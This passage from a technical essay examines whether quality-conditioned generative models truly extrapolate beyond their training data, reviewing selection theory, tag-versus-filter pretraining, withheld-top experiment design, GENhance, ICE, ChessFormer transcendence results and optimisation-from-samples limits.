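The distance between the two policies comes out to the same number. Russo measures it with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each action's probability:

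Σ b(a) × [q(a)/v − 1]² = (variance of q)/v².

The relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are equal at every state. When the new policy makes every choice this way, not just one, the relative gain in success is at least as large.

The theorem also describes selection as the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. The constraint is that a policy's chi-squared distance from the source, summed over the states that successful episodes visit, is at most the total action-influence. Among the policies that meet this constraint, the one that imitates successes has the largest improvement, calculated as if changing the policy did not affect which states come up. Methods that limit each update this way are called trust-region methods. A researcher usually chooses the limit, but here the data determine it.

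Russo's example of a weak gain is a choice between two levers. One succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the source pulls each half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Of its successes, 49.5% came from the first lever and 50.5% from the second. A policy that imitates those successes pulls the levers in these proportions, and its success rate is

0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005.

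Always pulling the better lever would succeed 50.5% of the time, so perfect selection closes 1% of the gap between the source and the best possible policy. The relative improvement is 0.00005/0.5 = 0.0001, which equals the action-influence, (0.005/0.5)². More data wouldn't help, because the policy has already learned its target perfectly. Repeatedly collecting new pulls from the improved policy and selecting again would help, but it would take about 230 rounds before the policy chose the better lever 99% of the time.

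Selection does much better when the actions differ more. In the earlier example of a safe and a bold move, the source reached ten points in 3.9% of its games. Selecting the successful games raises that chance to 23.3%, compared with a best possible chance of 30%. A conditioned model can therefore improve sixfold on its source's average without extrapolating.

Selection can leave a good action rare if the source seldom takes it. Selection multiplies an action's probability by q(a)/v, and since q(a) can't exceed 1, the factor can't exceed 1/v. Suppose the source succeeds about 1% of the time but, once in 10,000 attempts, makes a move that always succeeds. After perfect selection, the policy makes that move about 1% of the time. Its success rate roughly doubles to 2%, although a policy that always made the move would never fail. Russo proves a related result for policies that stay within a fixed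 distance of the source. If the source takes an action with a small probability δ, the chi-squared limit caps the action's new probability at an amount proportional to √δ, which is much stricter than the limits in common trust-region methods.

This suggests testing for selection by comparing probabilities rather than final scores. If 5% of the source's games from a chess position count as successes, imitating those successes can make a move at most 20 times as likely. If a conditioned model makes strong moves 200 times as likely as the unlabelled model does in many such positions, it isn't just selecting those games. The test needs a good estimate of the 5%, and networks often misjudge very small probabilities, so a few extreme ratios would not be convincing.

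Russo suggests using the size of the policy change to predict the improvement before testing the new policy. This requires only the two models and the successful episodes already in the data. But the equality holds for exact selection, which a trained network only approximates. In a deterministic setting such as text generation, Russo proves that a network whose total prediction loss per output exceeds the minimum by Δ has a success rate within √(Δ/2) of that of exact selection. An excess of 0.02 allows a difference of 10 percentage points. The theorem guarantees improvement only in the chosen measure of success, and a high return threshold can count lucky episodes as successes.

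### Tags and filters in language models

Korbak and colleagues compared the two approaches during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The three goals were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide. The conditioned model trained on all the text, with its good and bad tags. The filtered model trained only on documents whose average score passed a threshold, repeated several times so that both models trained on the same number of tokens.

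Filtering was a strong baseline. It came first or second on all three goals and beat the tags on code style. It did slightly worse than the tags on toxicity, where they cut the average score thirteenfold. This comparison is about how the methods use data and doesn't test extrapolation, because no tag asks for anything better than "good".

The tags had a clearer advantage in preserving general ability. Korbak and colleagues measured how closely each model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger language model, and filtering did worst of all the methods on two of the three goals. The differences were small on a set of language-understanding tasks after further training. For the goal of avoiding personal information, the scores were 72.5 with tags, 71.4 with filtering and 72.1 with ordinary pretraining. Filtering did better than tags on programming problems, and it was the only method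 that matched ordinary pretraining when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

The comparison is also complicated because the tags applied to sentences or lines, while the filter kept or discarded whole documents. A document with a good average score can contain a toxic sentence, and the filtered model learned to imitate that sentence too. A fairer filter would show the model every document but train it to predict only the good sentences. If that model matched the tagged one on toxicity, the finer selection would explain the tagged model's lead.

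*Introspective X Training* (2026) tests the effect of discarding data more directly. It sorts training text into quality tiers, puts a token for the tier before each piece, and compares models trained on only the top tier, the top two or the top three. All the models keep the tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of the lower-quality text. Including lower tiers consistently improved performance, and the advantage grew with training compute. One would expect this if the filtered models run short of new text, as the Atari imitators ran short of games.

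Lower-quality text can help even without tags. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares a large unfiltered collection of web text with several filtered versions. A one-billion-parameter network reached its lowest prediction loss, 3.37, when trained on the unfiltered text. The unfiltered text overtook the filtered versions only when both the network and the number of training steps were large enough. With a 15-million-parameter network, it seemed unlikely ever to overtake four of them, even after 100 billion tokens. A tagged model may therefore beat a filtered one because it was also trained on the text that the filter removed. To rule this out, the experiment needs an untagged model trained on everything.

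When good text is plentiful, training only on the best of it can produce a better model. In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter networks on the top-scoring fraction of a web collection so large that even the smallest fraction they used provided enough text without repetition. They scored documents with a classifier trained to distinguish a small, trusted set of texts from ordinary web pages. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on school science questions. But when the trusted set consisted of mathematical web pages, the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because the selected documents were too specialised.

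They also measured how well each network predicted the trusted texts. For most of the trusted sets, prediction improved with mild filtering and then got worse as the filter became stricter. For two of them, the strictest filters gave worse results than no filter. The classifier favours documents that are unlike ordinary web pages, and these resemble only part of the trusted set. The top 1% by such a score is therefore a different kind of text as well as a better one. If a conditioned model does better or worse than a model trained on that 1%, the difference may be more in subject or style than in quality.

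## Withhold the best data and ask for it

In a withheld-top design, the experimenter removes the best examples before training, whereas filtering keeps only those examples. The experimenter then asks the model for the missing quality level and compares its outputs with the withheld examples.

With the graded essays, the experimenter could remove every essay with a grade above 7 and train the model on the rest, along with their grades. The experimenter then asks the model for essays of grade 8, 9 and 10. Graders who took no part in labelling or training score these essays mixed with some of the removed ones, without knowing which are which.

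Withholding the best data is the most direct test of extrapolation because the training data then has no examples at the requested level for the model to select. If every training essay is graded 7 or lower, a model that only selects among them cannot average more than 7. The cutoff is also a more reliable ceiling than the best essay in an ordinary dataset, because many essays lie just below it and the result doesn't depend on one lucky essay. The experimenter also knows from the withheld essays that the writers could do better.

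The removed essays also help with scoring. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) points out a circularity in evaluating models that extrapolate. The usual quality measures compare outputs with real examples of the requested kind, but when a model extrapolates, there are no such examples. An experimenter who has withheld the essays can use them for the comparison.

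The result is easier to interpret when compared with the same model asked for a 7 and with an identical network trained on all the essays. Suppose the model trained without the top essays averages 6.8 when asked for a 7 and 7.9 when asked for a 9, while the network trained on everything averages 8.3 when asked for a 9. Asking for a 9 has produced 1.1 of the 1.5 points that the missing essays would have added. If the network trained on everything also averaged only 6.8 when asked for a 9, the problem would be in the labels or the network, and the first model's failure to score higher would not be evidence about extrapolation.

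A model whose outputs exceed the quality threshold of its training data has done more than reproduce the best of that data, but it may not have extrapolated. It could also have exceeded the threshold by averaging out errors or recombining parts of different examples. This matters for chess models trained only on games below a rating cut-off.

### How far above the threshold to ask

If the request is only slightly above the threshold, errors in the labels can make the test too easy. In the invented dataset, where the scoring error has a standard deviation of 5, removing every text with a recorded score above 70 takes out about 370 of the 10,000 texts but leaves about 60 whose true quality is above 70, because their recorded scores are too low. The best of these has a true quality of about 78, so a few outputs at 75 would be weak evidence that the model exceeds its training data. Requesting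 80 is safer, but only about 36 of the removed texts have recorded scores that high, so there are fewer examples to compare with.

Failure is also hard to interpret when the requested quality is far above the threshold, because a model may continue a trend only a short distance beyond its training data. The experimenter should therefore again vary the requested quality. The data below the threshold should span a wide range of quality, because a model trained only on essays graded 1 to 3 has seen little of how essays improve.

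### Requests for numbers absent from training

Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, tested conditioning without search or ranking. They trained networks to write text with a requested length or star rating, left part of the range out of training, then requested the missing values. For length, they trained on sentences of up to 20 words and asked for 21 to 30. For sentiment, they trained on Yelp reviews with one to three stars and asked for four or five.

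They also varied how the network received the number. It was given either a separately learned vector for each value, a pattern of waves computed from the value, the number itself, or the number repeated many times. The table shows how often the output had exactly the requested value. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time.

| Form of the request | 21–30 words, LSTM | 21–30 words, Transformer | 4–5 stars, LSTM | 4–5 stars, Transformer |
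|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector for each value | 10.0% | 11.1% | 14% | 2% |
| Wave pattern | 8.9% | 13.3% | 12% | 20% |
| The number itself | 93.3% | 62.2% | 16% | not tested |
| The number, repeated | 100% | 7.8% | 20% | 18% |

In the best case, control over length extrapolated almost perfectly beyond the training data, but the result depended heavily on how the requested length was encoded. If each length has its own learned vector, the vector for 25 is useless when training never adjusted it. A network that receives the number 25 as input can apply what it learned from 15 and 20.

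The length result doesn't carry over to quality, however. At every step the network also received a count of the words written so far, so it could succeed by learning to stop when the count matched the request. That rule is the same at 28 words as at 18. A model asked for higher quality has no similar count from which to work out how good the next sentence has to be.

On sentiment, no network matched the requested rating more than 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five ratings, compared with 43% to 54% for ratings within the training range. The size of the misses is more informative. If half the requests were for four stars and half for five, a model that wrote only three-star reviews would have a mean squared error of 2.5. The best network's error was 1.8, so its reviews were only slightly more positive than upper-tail selection would produce. Even that difference is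 uncertain, because the classifier that rated the reviews was right only about 65% of the time.

In the other direction, the networks trained on two- to five-star reviews and had to write one-star reviews. The best accuracy was 37%. But the lowest mean squared error was 1.7, which is higher than the error of 1 that a model would get by always writing two-star reviews if the classifier made no mistakes.

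The failure was even clearer in a test outside language. *Sampling String Vacua Using Generative Models* (2025) describes a Transformer that generates candidate string theory solutions with a requested value of a whole-number property. The training values ran from 4 to 34, and accuracy was close to zero when the researchers requested values outside that range.

### GENhance: steer, then rank

*Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation* (Chan, Madani and colleagues, 2021) introduces GENhance, a system meant to produce outputs better than any in its training data. Its encoder turns a text into a vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into text. Training pushes one number in the vector to be higher for the better of any two texts. To improve a review, GENhance encodes it, raises that number slightly and decodes the result. The encoder then ranks thousands of these outputs.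 GENhance doesn't take a requested quality level as input, but raising the number serves a similar purpose.

The text experiment used movie reviews in five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive. In the harder version, Chan and colleagues removed both positive classes, which left 4,934 reviews. They started from neutral reviews, generated 25,000 candidates and kept the 1,000 that ranked highest. A separate classifier, trained on all five classes, judged 87.7% of these positive and 21.4% strongly positive. The main baseline, an ordinary generator with a separate ranking network but no steering, scored 65.1% and 11.4%.

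Ranking has less effect in a larger pool, so results for the top 10,000 candidates help to separate its effect from that of steering. In that pool, 23.8% of the unsteered baseline's outputs were positive, compared with 76.3% of GENhance's. The baseline therefore relied mostly on ranking, while GENhance relied mostly on steering.

Chan and colleagues also asked three people to compare GENhance's outputs with real, mildly positive reviews that had been removed from the training data. Across 100 pairs, the judges found the GENhance review more positive in 45% and the real one more positive in 48%. They found the real review more fluent in 50% of pairs and the GENhance review more fluent in 34%. So the system reached the lower of the two missing classes, though with less fluent reviews, and only about a fifth of its best outputs reached the higher class.

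The protein experiment withheld none of the best data, so it tests whether a model can exceed the best variant in the data. The researchers generated 250,000 variants of part of the human protein ACE2 and used the program FoldX to estimate each one's ddG, the change in energy relative to the natural protein. Lower values mean greater stability. GENhance trained on the more stable half of the variants. Of its top 100 sequences, 77% were more stable than the best variant in the data, compared with 3% for the unsteered baseline. Ranking doesn't explain the gap, because the baseline's figure rose only to 7% when GENhance's encoder ranked the baseline's sequences.

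GENhance also generated 250,000 candidates, so the number of tries was equal. Of its top 1,000 sequences, 385 beat the best variant, far more than plain imitation would produce. But a model that wrote only sequences like the best 0.26% of all such variants would also be expected to beat the best of 250,000 about 385 times in as many tries. Withholding every variant above a threshold well below the best one would have ruled out that explanation.

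### Many small improvements instead of one large request

In *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) avoided requesting an unfamiliar level. Their method, Iterative Controlled Extrapolation (ICE), learns edits that make small improvements within the training range, then repeats them until the output leaves that range. They assumed that an edit that slightly improves a decent review would also improve a good one.

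A pretrained language model made the training pairs by filling in blanked-out parts of examples. A scoring network trained only on the permitted range rated both versions, and pairs with similar scores were kept. A second network, the editor, learned to turn one version into the other, given an "increase" or "decrease" tag. At test time the editor ran ten times in a row. In one variant of the method, it proposed five edits each time and the scoring network picked the best.

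For sentiment, they trained on Yelp reviews with two to four stars and asked for edits that moved a review's rating above 4.5 or below 1.5. They also trained a conventional quality-conditioned model, which received the target rating as a number. A network trained on all five ratings judged whether each edited review reached its target. The table shows the percentage that did, averaged over the positive and negative directions.

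| Method | Targets inside the range (2.5 and 3.5) | Targets outside it (1.5 and 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random gap-filling, once | 31.0 | 5.6 |
| Random gap-filling, ten rounds with ranking | 66.3 | 32.4 |
| Quality-conditioned model | 77.3 | 21.5 |
| GENhance, one output | 28.7 | 4.4 |
| GENhance, best of 50 | 90.8 | 38.7 |
| GENhance, best of 100 | 95.4 | 55.0 |
| ICE without ranking | 94.7 | 37.6 |
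| ICE with ranking | 92.1 | 61.0 |

The quality-conditioned model met 77.3% of requests inside the range and 21.5% outside it. Padmakumar and colleagues note that the model trained only on small edits, which made large ones hard. We can't tell how much the unfamiliar number contributed to the drop, because they don't report how often the model passed 4.5 when asked for a 4.

Ranking raised GENhance's success rate outside the range from 4.4% with one output to 55.0% with the best of 100. Random gap-filling with ranking beat the quality-conditioned model outside the range, although it generated proposals without learning about sentiment. ICE reached 37.6% without ranking, so repeated edits also work on their own.

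The protein experiment used ACE2 data, with training limited to ddG values from −4 to 10 and targets of −5, −6 and −7. The share of ICE's sequences below −5 was 0.1% after two rounds, 4.2% after five and 36.2% after ten. Without ranking, 6.2% were below −5 after ten rounds.

Over all 10,000 sequences, ICE with ranking averaged −4.66, beyond everything in its training range, which rules out selection from the labelled data. But random gap-filling with ranking averaged −4.33, also outside that range, so search was enough to leave it. Using the trained editor lowered the average by a further 0.33.

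In the third task, on a virus shell used in gene therapy, the training variants were worse than the natural protein, and generation started from the natural protein. ICE produced better variants 22.3% of the time with ranking and 18.8% without it, while ranked gap-filling did so 6.4% of the time. The learned edits accounted for most of the success on this task, but most of the gains were small. Only 3.6% of the sequences from ICE with ranking passed a fitness of 1, and 0.2% passed 2.

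### Later results on the same tasks

In *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains*, Hager, Khan and colleagues (2025) replaced ICE's training pairs with longer paths. To make these paths, they ran a random search that proposed small changes and accepted or rejected them according to a score. They then picked a few states from each path and trained a network to go from one to the next. They couldn't reproduce ICE's published results with the released code, and ICE's authors told them that the procedure varies widely between runs, so the ICE figures here are the published ones. The table shows the percentage of ACE2 sequences below each ddG value.

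| Method | Below −2.5 (inside the range) | Below −5 | Below −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random gap-filling with ranking | 95.4 | 22.0 | 0.1 |
| GENhance with ranking | 97.8 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| ICE with ranking | 97.4 | 36.1 | 1.9 |
| Random search | 99.5 | 27.0 | 0.5 |
| Network trained on the search paths | 93.8 | 74.8 | 46.4 |

The GENhance row probably overstates that method's performance, because Padmakumar and colleagues used the released model, which Chan and colleagues had trained on data that included the sequences below −4.

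The last row is the best evidence of extrapolation in these studies. The network was trained on results from a search in which one sequence in 200 scored below −7, yet nearly half of the sequences it generated did. Running the search for ten times as many steps still produced a much smaller share. The remaining doubt is that FoldX supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so a sequence that scored well only because of FoldX's errors would count as a success.

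In the sentiment experiment, by contrast, the trained network moved 73.4% of reviews beyond the training range in a single step, but the search it learned from had done so for 80.9%. The search's outputs had therefore put the withheld level back into the training data, and the network reproduced it faster.

Hager and colleagues also removed the scores from the training paths. With fixed-length paths, 78.5% of the ACE2 sequences were below −5, compared with 74.8% when the network predicted a score at each step. Scores helped in one variable-length version (71.4% with them, 47.8% without), but the best results didn't need them. The network had learned a direction of improvement and went further than its examples without being given a target score.

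In a small demonstration of this in the same paper, the task is to find the best sequence of 16 zeros and ones, where each digit raises or lowers the score independently of the others. A search of 10,000 steps reached a score of 244.7. A network trained on the steps that improved the score then reached the maximum, 314.2, on its fourth step. The search may have been only one digit short of the best sequence. The network could exceed the search's score because each digit has the same effect in good sequences as in bad ones.

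### How the withheld level gets back in

Even if the best examples are withheld from the labelled data, the model may have learned from similar ones in pretraining. Both text systems started from language models pretrained on large amounts of web text, which must include very positive reviews. Hager and colleagues left out instruction-tuned chat models because these will write a five-star review if asked. An experimenter can estimate the effect of pretraining by removing the quality label and counting how often the pretrained model's outputs still pass the threshold. In GENhance's harder test, the unsteered generator was fine-tuned only on neutral and negative reviews, yet the classifier judged 3.1% of its top 10,000 outputs strongly positive. Training the same network from random starting weights is a stricter check. If that takes too much compute, replacing the star ratings with an unfamiliar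 scale, such as 340, 420 and 500 for two, three and four stars, at least prevents the model from using what it learned in pretraining about the words "five stars".

An unlabelled corpus can leak in the same way. Padmakumar and colleagues assume a small labelled dataset and a much larger unlabelled one, on which they train the gap-filling model. *ProteinGuide* (2025) similarly uses about 2,000 labelled sequences to steer a general protein model towards values higher than any of the labels. Success means exceeding the labelled data, but the general model may have trained on unlabelled proteins that were already better. To check, the experimenter can score the corpus with the independent scorer, delete everything above the threshold and retrain. If full retraining is impossible, searching the corpus for the model's best outputs will at least catch copying.

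The scorer that evaluates the final outputs should cover the withheld quality level, or it can't identify success. The scorer that ranks candidates or guides the search must not be trained on any data from that level. Testing the guiding scorer on the withheld examples is a rough check for this, because accuracy far above the threshold would need an explanation. In the virus-shell task, the guiding scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with measured fitness on the training data and 0.34 on the withheld data. On ACE2, its average prediction levelled off near −3.6, while the true average according to FoldX was −4.66.

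Researchers can leak information about the withheld level by choosing settings based on results there. For sentiment, Padmakumar and colleagues compared four ways of blanking out text, whose success outside the training range varied from 42.9% to 61.0%, and reported the best as their main result. Researchers can avoid this leak by dividing the removed data into two bands, choosing settings on the lower band and keeping the upper one for the final test. *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) uses a validation set like the lower band, in which every example scores above the whole training set, to test which validation measures best predict true quality.

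Near-duplicates are harder to remove, because nearly identical sequences can fall on opposite sides of a score threshold. Each ACE2 variant has at most eight mutations, so any two differ in no more than 16 of the 83 positions. A sequence with a ddG of −4.1 may differ from one at −3.9 by a single amino acid. The experimenter can measure how many edits separate each output from the nearest training example and report success at each distance. Padmakumar and colleagues did something similar for the virus shell, but measured distance from the natural protein. About 20% of the outputs with more than 20 edits were still better than the natural protein. A stronger test is to delete every training example within a few edits of a withheld one and retrain the model.

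### Why good predictions may not lead to the maximum

These experiments succeeded or failed for reasons that depended on the task, and a theoretical result suggests that a general rule is unlikely. In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) proved that it can be impossible to find a near-best option from scored examples alone. This can happen even when the examples are enough to predict the score of almost any option, and when a good option would be easy to find by looking up exact scores.

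Their theorem covers problems such as choosing k billboards to reach as many different people as possible. Suppose the data list many sets of billboards and how many people each set reached. Some billboards belong to districts of k billboards each. In one district, each additional billboard reaches new people, so the best choice is that whole district. In the others, the first few billboards do equally well, but later ones mostly reach the same people. The remaining billboards belong to no district, and a large enough number of them reaches everyone.

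A small set in the data almost never contains more than a few billboards from any one district, so the good district scores like the others. A large set almost always contains enough of the remaining billboards to reach everyone, so the districts don't affect its score. A network can therefore predict nearly every score accurately without any information about which district to choose.

Balkanski and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum in such problems, however long it runs, if the number of examples grows only as a power of the number of billboards, n. The best possible guarantee shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 2^(−c√(log n)) for some constant c. With exact scores for any set, simply adding the best next billboard each time guarantees 63% of the maximum. (The 2026 review of these results in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven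 Optimization* prints √n in place of √(log n), apparently by mistake.)

The review adds two later results about finding a minimum. One concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so following the slope downhill leads to the minimum. For some families of these functions with values between 0 and 1, a learner can make the average prediction error small, but no method can guarantee getting much closer than 0.5 to the minimum from a reasonable number of examples. The same limit holds for a family of submodular functions, in which each added element contributes less as the set grows. In each case, the limit arises because the best option lies in a tiny region that hardly affects average accuracy.

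The theorems concern worst-case guarantees of getting near the true maximum, so none of this proves that a model can't exceed its training data. But they do mean that low prediction error on held-out data is no reason to trust a model's response when it is asked for the best.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A guarantee is possible if the problem has a simpler structure. When each element adds a fixed amount to the score, a method can estimate those amounts from ordinary examples and combine the best elements, even if no example contained them all. The task with 16 zeros and ones nearly fits this description. The guarantee weakens as the elements interact more. Balkanski and colleagues measure this interaction by a curvature c, which is 0 when an element's contribution never changes and 1 when other elements can make it worthless. Their method guarantees about (1 − c)² of the maximum,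 which is 64% at c = 0.2 and 25% at c = 0.5.

Another option is to require every predicted score to be within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² of the truth. Repeatedly adding the best next element then works almost as well as it does with exact scores, but few learned models could meet this condition. More informative data also helps. If the examples list which people each set of billboards reached, not just how many, an algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum under some conditions on how the examples were drawn. A third approach lowers the goal from finding the best option overall to finding the best in a fresh sample. Good average prediction is then enough, but this goal is close to upper-tail selection.

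*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* proposes requiring accurate predictions only for the options that the search examines. For the method that adds the best next element at each step, the paper proves a guarantee that depends on the prediction error along the search path. When choosing ten elements, the method guarantees 65% of the maximum with exact scores, 59% if every prediction on the path is within 1% of the truth, and 30% if every prediction is within 10%. For convex functions, the slope has to be accurate along the path, and the final error grows in proportion to the slope error.

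The path leads out of the data, where nobody can check the predictions without new measurements. The researchers say that the theorem motivates their method, UGTL, but does not cover it. In one illustration, they sampled 50,000 points from a known function of two variables, kept the worst 60%, and built paths of improving points from them. UGTL's paths moved smoothly towards the missing high-value region. An earlier method, which chose nearby improvements without regard to direction, produced paths that made limited progress.

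ICE depends on the same kind of assumption, that an edit which helps below the threshold also helps above it. Padmakumar and colleagues doubt that this holds equally in every domain. A withheld-top experiment can settle what the training data can't, at least for the range between the threshold and the best removed example.

Knowledge of how the data arose can also help a model generate data like what was withheld. *SEDGE* (2026) generated artificial data from hidden variables, removed the region where one variable was low and another high, and trained five models on the rest. The model that used the true pattern of links between hidden and visible variables came closest to the removed data. That pattern was known because the data was artificial, whereas the links between an essay's features and its grade are mostly unknown.

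## Rule out averaged errors and recombined parts

When the best examples are withheld from training, a gain could still come from averaging out errors or recombining parts of different examples. Neither requires a quality label, so an experimenter who wants to attribute the gain to the request for high quality must measure how much of it appears without a label.

### How a majority beats its members

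Error averaging is the subject of *Transcendence*. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, a model f̂ transcends k experts, f_1 to f_k, if its average reward R is higher than any of theirs:

R(f̂) > max R(f_i), where i runs from 1 to k.

If every expert is equally likely to have supplied the output for any given input, a perfect imitator's average reward is the mean of the experts' average rewards. Under these conditions, a model that samples from its learned probabilities therefore never outperforms the best expert, however much data it has.

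It can do so at a low temperature. Temperature, written τ, is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it picks an output. In its usual form, it changes the probability p(y) to

p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks its most likely output.

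Suppose that in one position the players in the data find the best move 40% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over 20 other moves, at 3% each. A model that samples at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, each move's probability becomes proportional to its square, which is 0.16 for the best move and a total of 0.018 for the 20 mistakes, so the model finds the best move 90% of the time. Near zero, it always does. But if the other 60% of players all make the same mistake, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the model's success rate to 31%, and near zero the model makes that mistake every time. Lowering the temperature works like taking a majority vote among the players, which helps only when their mistakes differ.

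Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if it would also do so by always choosing its most likely output. They give two cases where this happens. In one, several experts each answer perfectly on their own share of the inputs and guess at random on the rest, so the right answer always gets the most votes. In the other, a single expert answers correctly except for occasional random slips, so a model can beat that expert by averaging out the expert's errors over time.

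### ChessFormer

To test the theory, they trained three versions of ChessFormer, a network with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The network reads a game as a string of characters in standard notation and predicts the next character. It isn't given the board or the rules, and it loses the game if it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts.

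No version received any ratings. Each game's text includes the result, but only after the moves, so the result can't be used to request good play.

Each version played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 versions reached ratings of about 1500, which is nearly 500 points above the strongest players in the 1000 version's data. These two versions exceeded their cut-offs only at low temperatures, and the 1500 version did not exceed its own.

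The weakest Stockfish level was rated about 1550. The chess model Allie's measured rating was higher against stronger opponents, so these ratings may be somewhat inflated too. Inflation wouldn't explain the difference between temperatures, since the opponents were the same at every temperature.

In an analysis of 100 games by the 1000 version, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning after its move rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Much of that increase came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the gain came mainly from the vote removing blunders.

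Zhang and colleagues attribute the third version's failure to a lack of diversity. They took positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games and measured how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves. The choices were spread most evenly among players rated up to 1000 and least evenly among players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way.

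That is plausible, but it rests on three datasets, and the spread could narrow because better players agree on good moves. The results would also fit a limit near 1500 for a network of this size that isn't given the board position. Training a larger network on the same three sets of games would help decide between these explanations.

For quality conditioning, the first two versions matter more. A model trained with rating labels on games by players rated up to 1000 might be asked to play at 1500 and reach 1450 when it plays its most likely moves. This would look like nearly perfect extrapolation on a plot of achieved against requested level, but ChessFormer reached about the same strength from the same kind of data without a requested level. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

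### Specialists and combined knowledge

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* names three ways a model can outperform the best source in its training data: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. The experiments use a network of facts that has the structure of a real database but invented names, so the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. Each simulated expert has some true and some false beliefs and writes short paragraphs about them. GPT-2, a small language model, trains on these paragraphs and then has to complete sentences stating the true facts.

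In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts. A model trained on data from 100 experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' level at a temperature of 1. The most likely answer is usually right because, on average, 20 of the 100 experts agree on the correct answer to a question. If the other 80 divide among 50 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets fewer than two votes on average.

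The result depends on having many experts because each one's false beliefs are fixed. With a single expert, the most likely answer would be whatever that expert believes, and no temperature would correct a false belief. Adjusting the temperature can correct the occasional random slips in Zhang and colleagues' single-expert case, because that expert gets the same question right on most other occasions.

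In skill selection, experts write more about what they know. If a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, each scores 60% on an even mixture. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text at a temperature of 1 scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, which beats both experts. The proof that plain sampling can't do this doesn't apply here because it assumes that the experts contribute equally to every input.

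For two experts a and b, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* proves that beating both by plain imitation requires

average of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected reward on an input and g is the expert's share of the training text for it. The better expert on a question must, on the whole, be the one who wrote more about it. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in both fields. In the experiments, the model approached perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

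Skill generalisation applies to questions that no expert can answer. One expert might know that Ann's sister is Beth, and another might know where Beth works, but neither knows where Ann's sister works. The researchers trained a larger, billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that single experts knew. It correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that spanned two experts, compared with 20% for a baseline that uses simple word associations. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%.

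Accuracy passed 60% when the model could first write down the intermediate name. Some expert could then answer each step, so the task required selection rather than generalisation. An experimenter who lets one model reason in writing before it answers should therefore let every model in the comparison do the same.

### Joining parts of different examples

Chen and colleagues' shortest-path demonstration is the best-known case of recombination by a model that takes a requested return. They trained the model on 1,000 random walks of ten steps each on a graph of 20 nodes. The model also predicted which returns were possible from its current node, and the program multiplied those predictions by a weight that favored short paths. The weight for a path of k steps was (T + 1 − k)¹⁰, where T is the maximum number of steps, so a path of three steps got about 110 times the weight of one with six.

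Chen and colleagues checked the generated paths against the training walks and found that 84.2% appeared whole inside a recorded walk. The remaining 15.8% were original, which they attribute to joining segments of different walks. An original path isn't necessarily shorter than the best recorded route from the same node, so the share that beat the data may be lower than 15.8%. They note that they used the preference for short paths only in this demonstration, so the demonstration isn't evidence that their Atari and robot models recombine segments of their training data.

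Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a counterexample in which return conditioning fails to combine parts of different recordings, even with unlimited data. Some recorded players start at state A and move to state C half the time, but there they always choose an action worth nothing. Others start at state B, move to C, and choose an action worth one point. The best plan from A is to move to C and take the point, and the recordings contain both steps.

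If a model starts at A and is asked for one point, the undefined 0/0 case comes up again, because nobody who started at A ever scored. If it is asked for zero, it moves to C half the time and then does what zero-scoring players did there. It can score only if the request changes from zero at A to one at C, and even then it succeeds only half the time. A model that also conditions on earlier steps, as Decision Transformer does, fails even with the changing request, because no player who came from A took the point. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of later states, finds the plan easily. It learns that C is worth one point to anyone who reaches it, then that A is worth the same.

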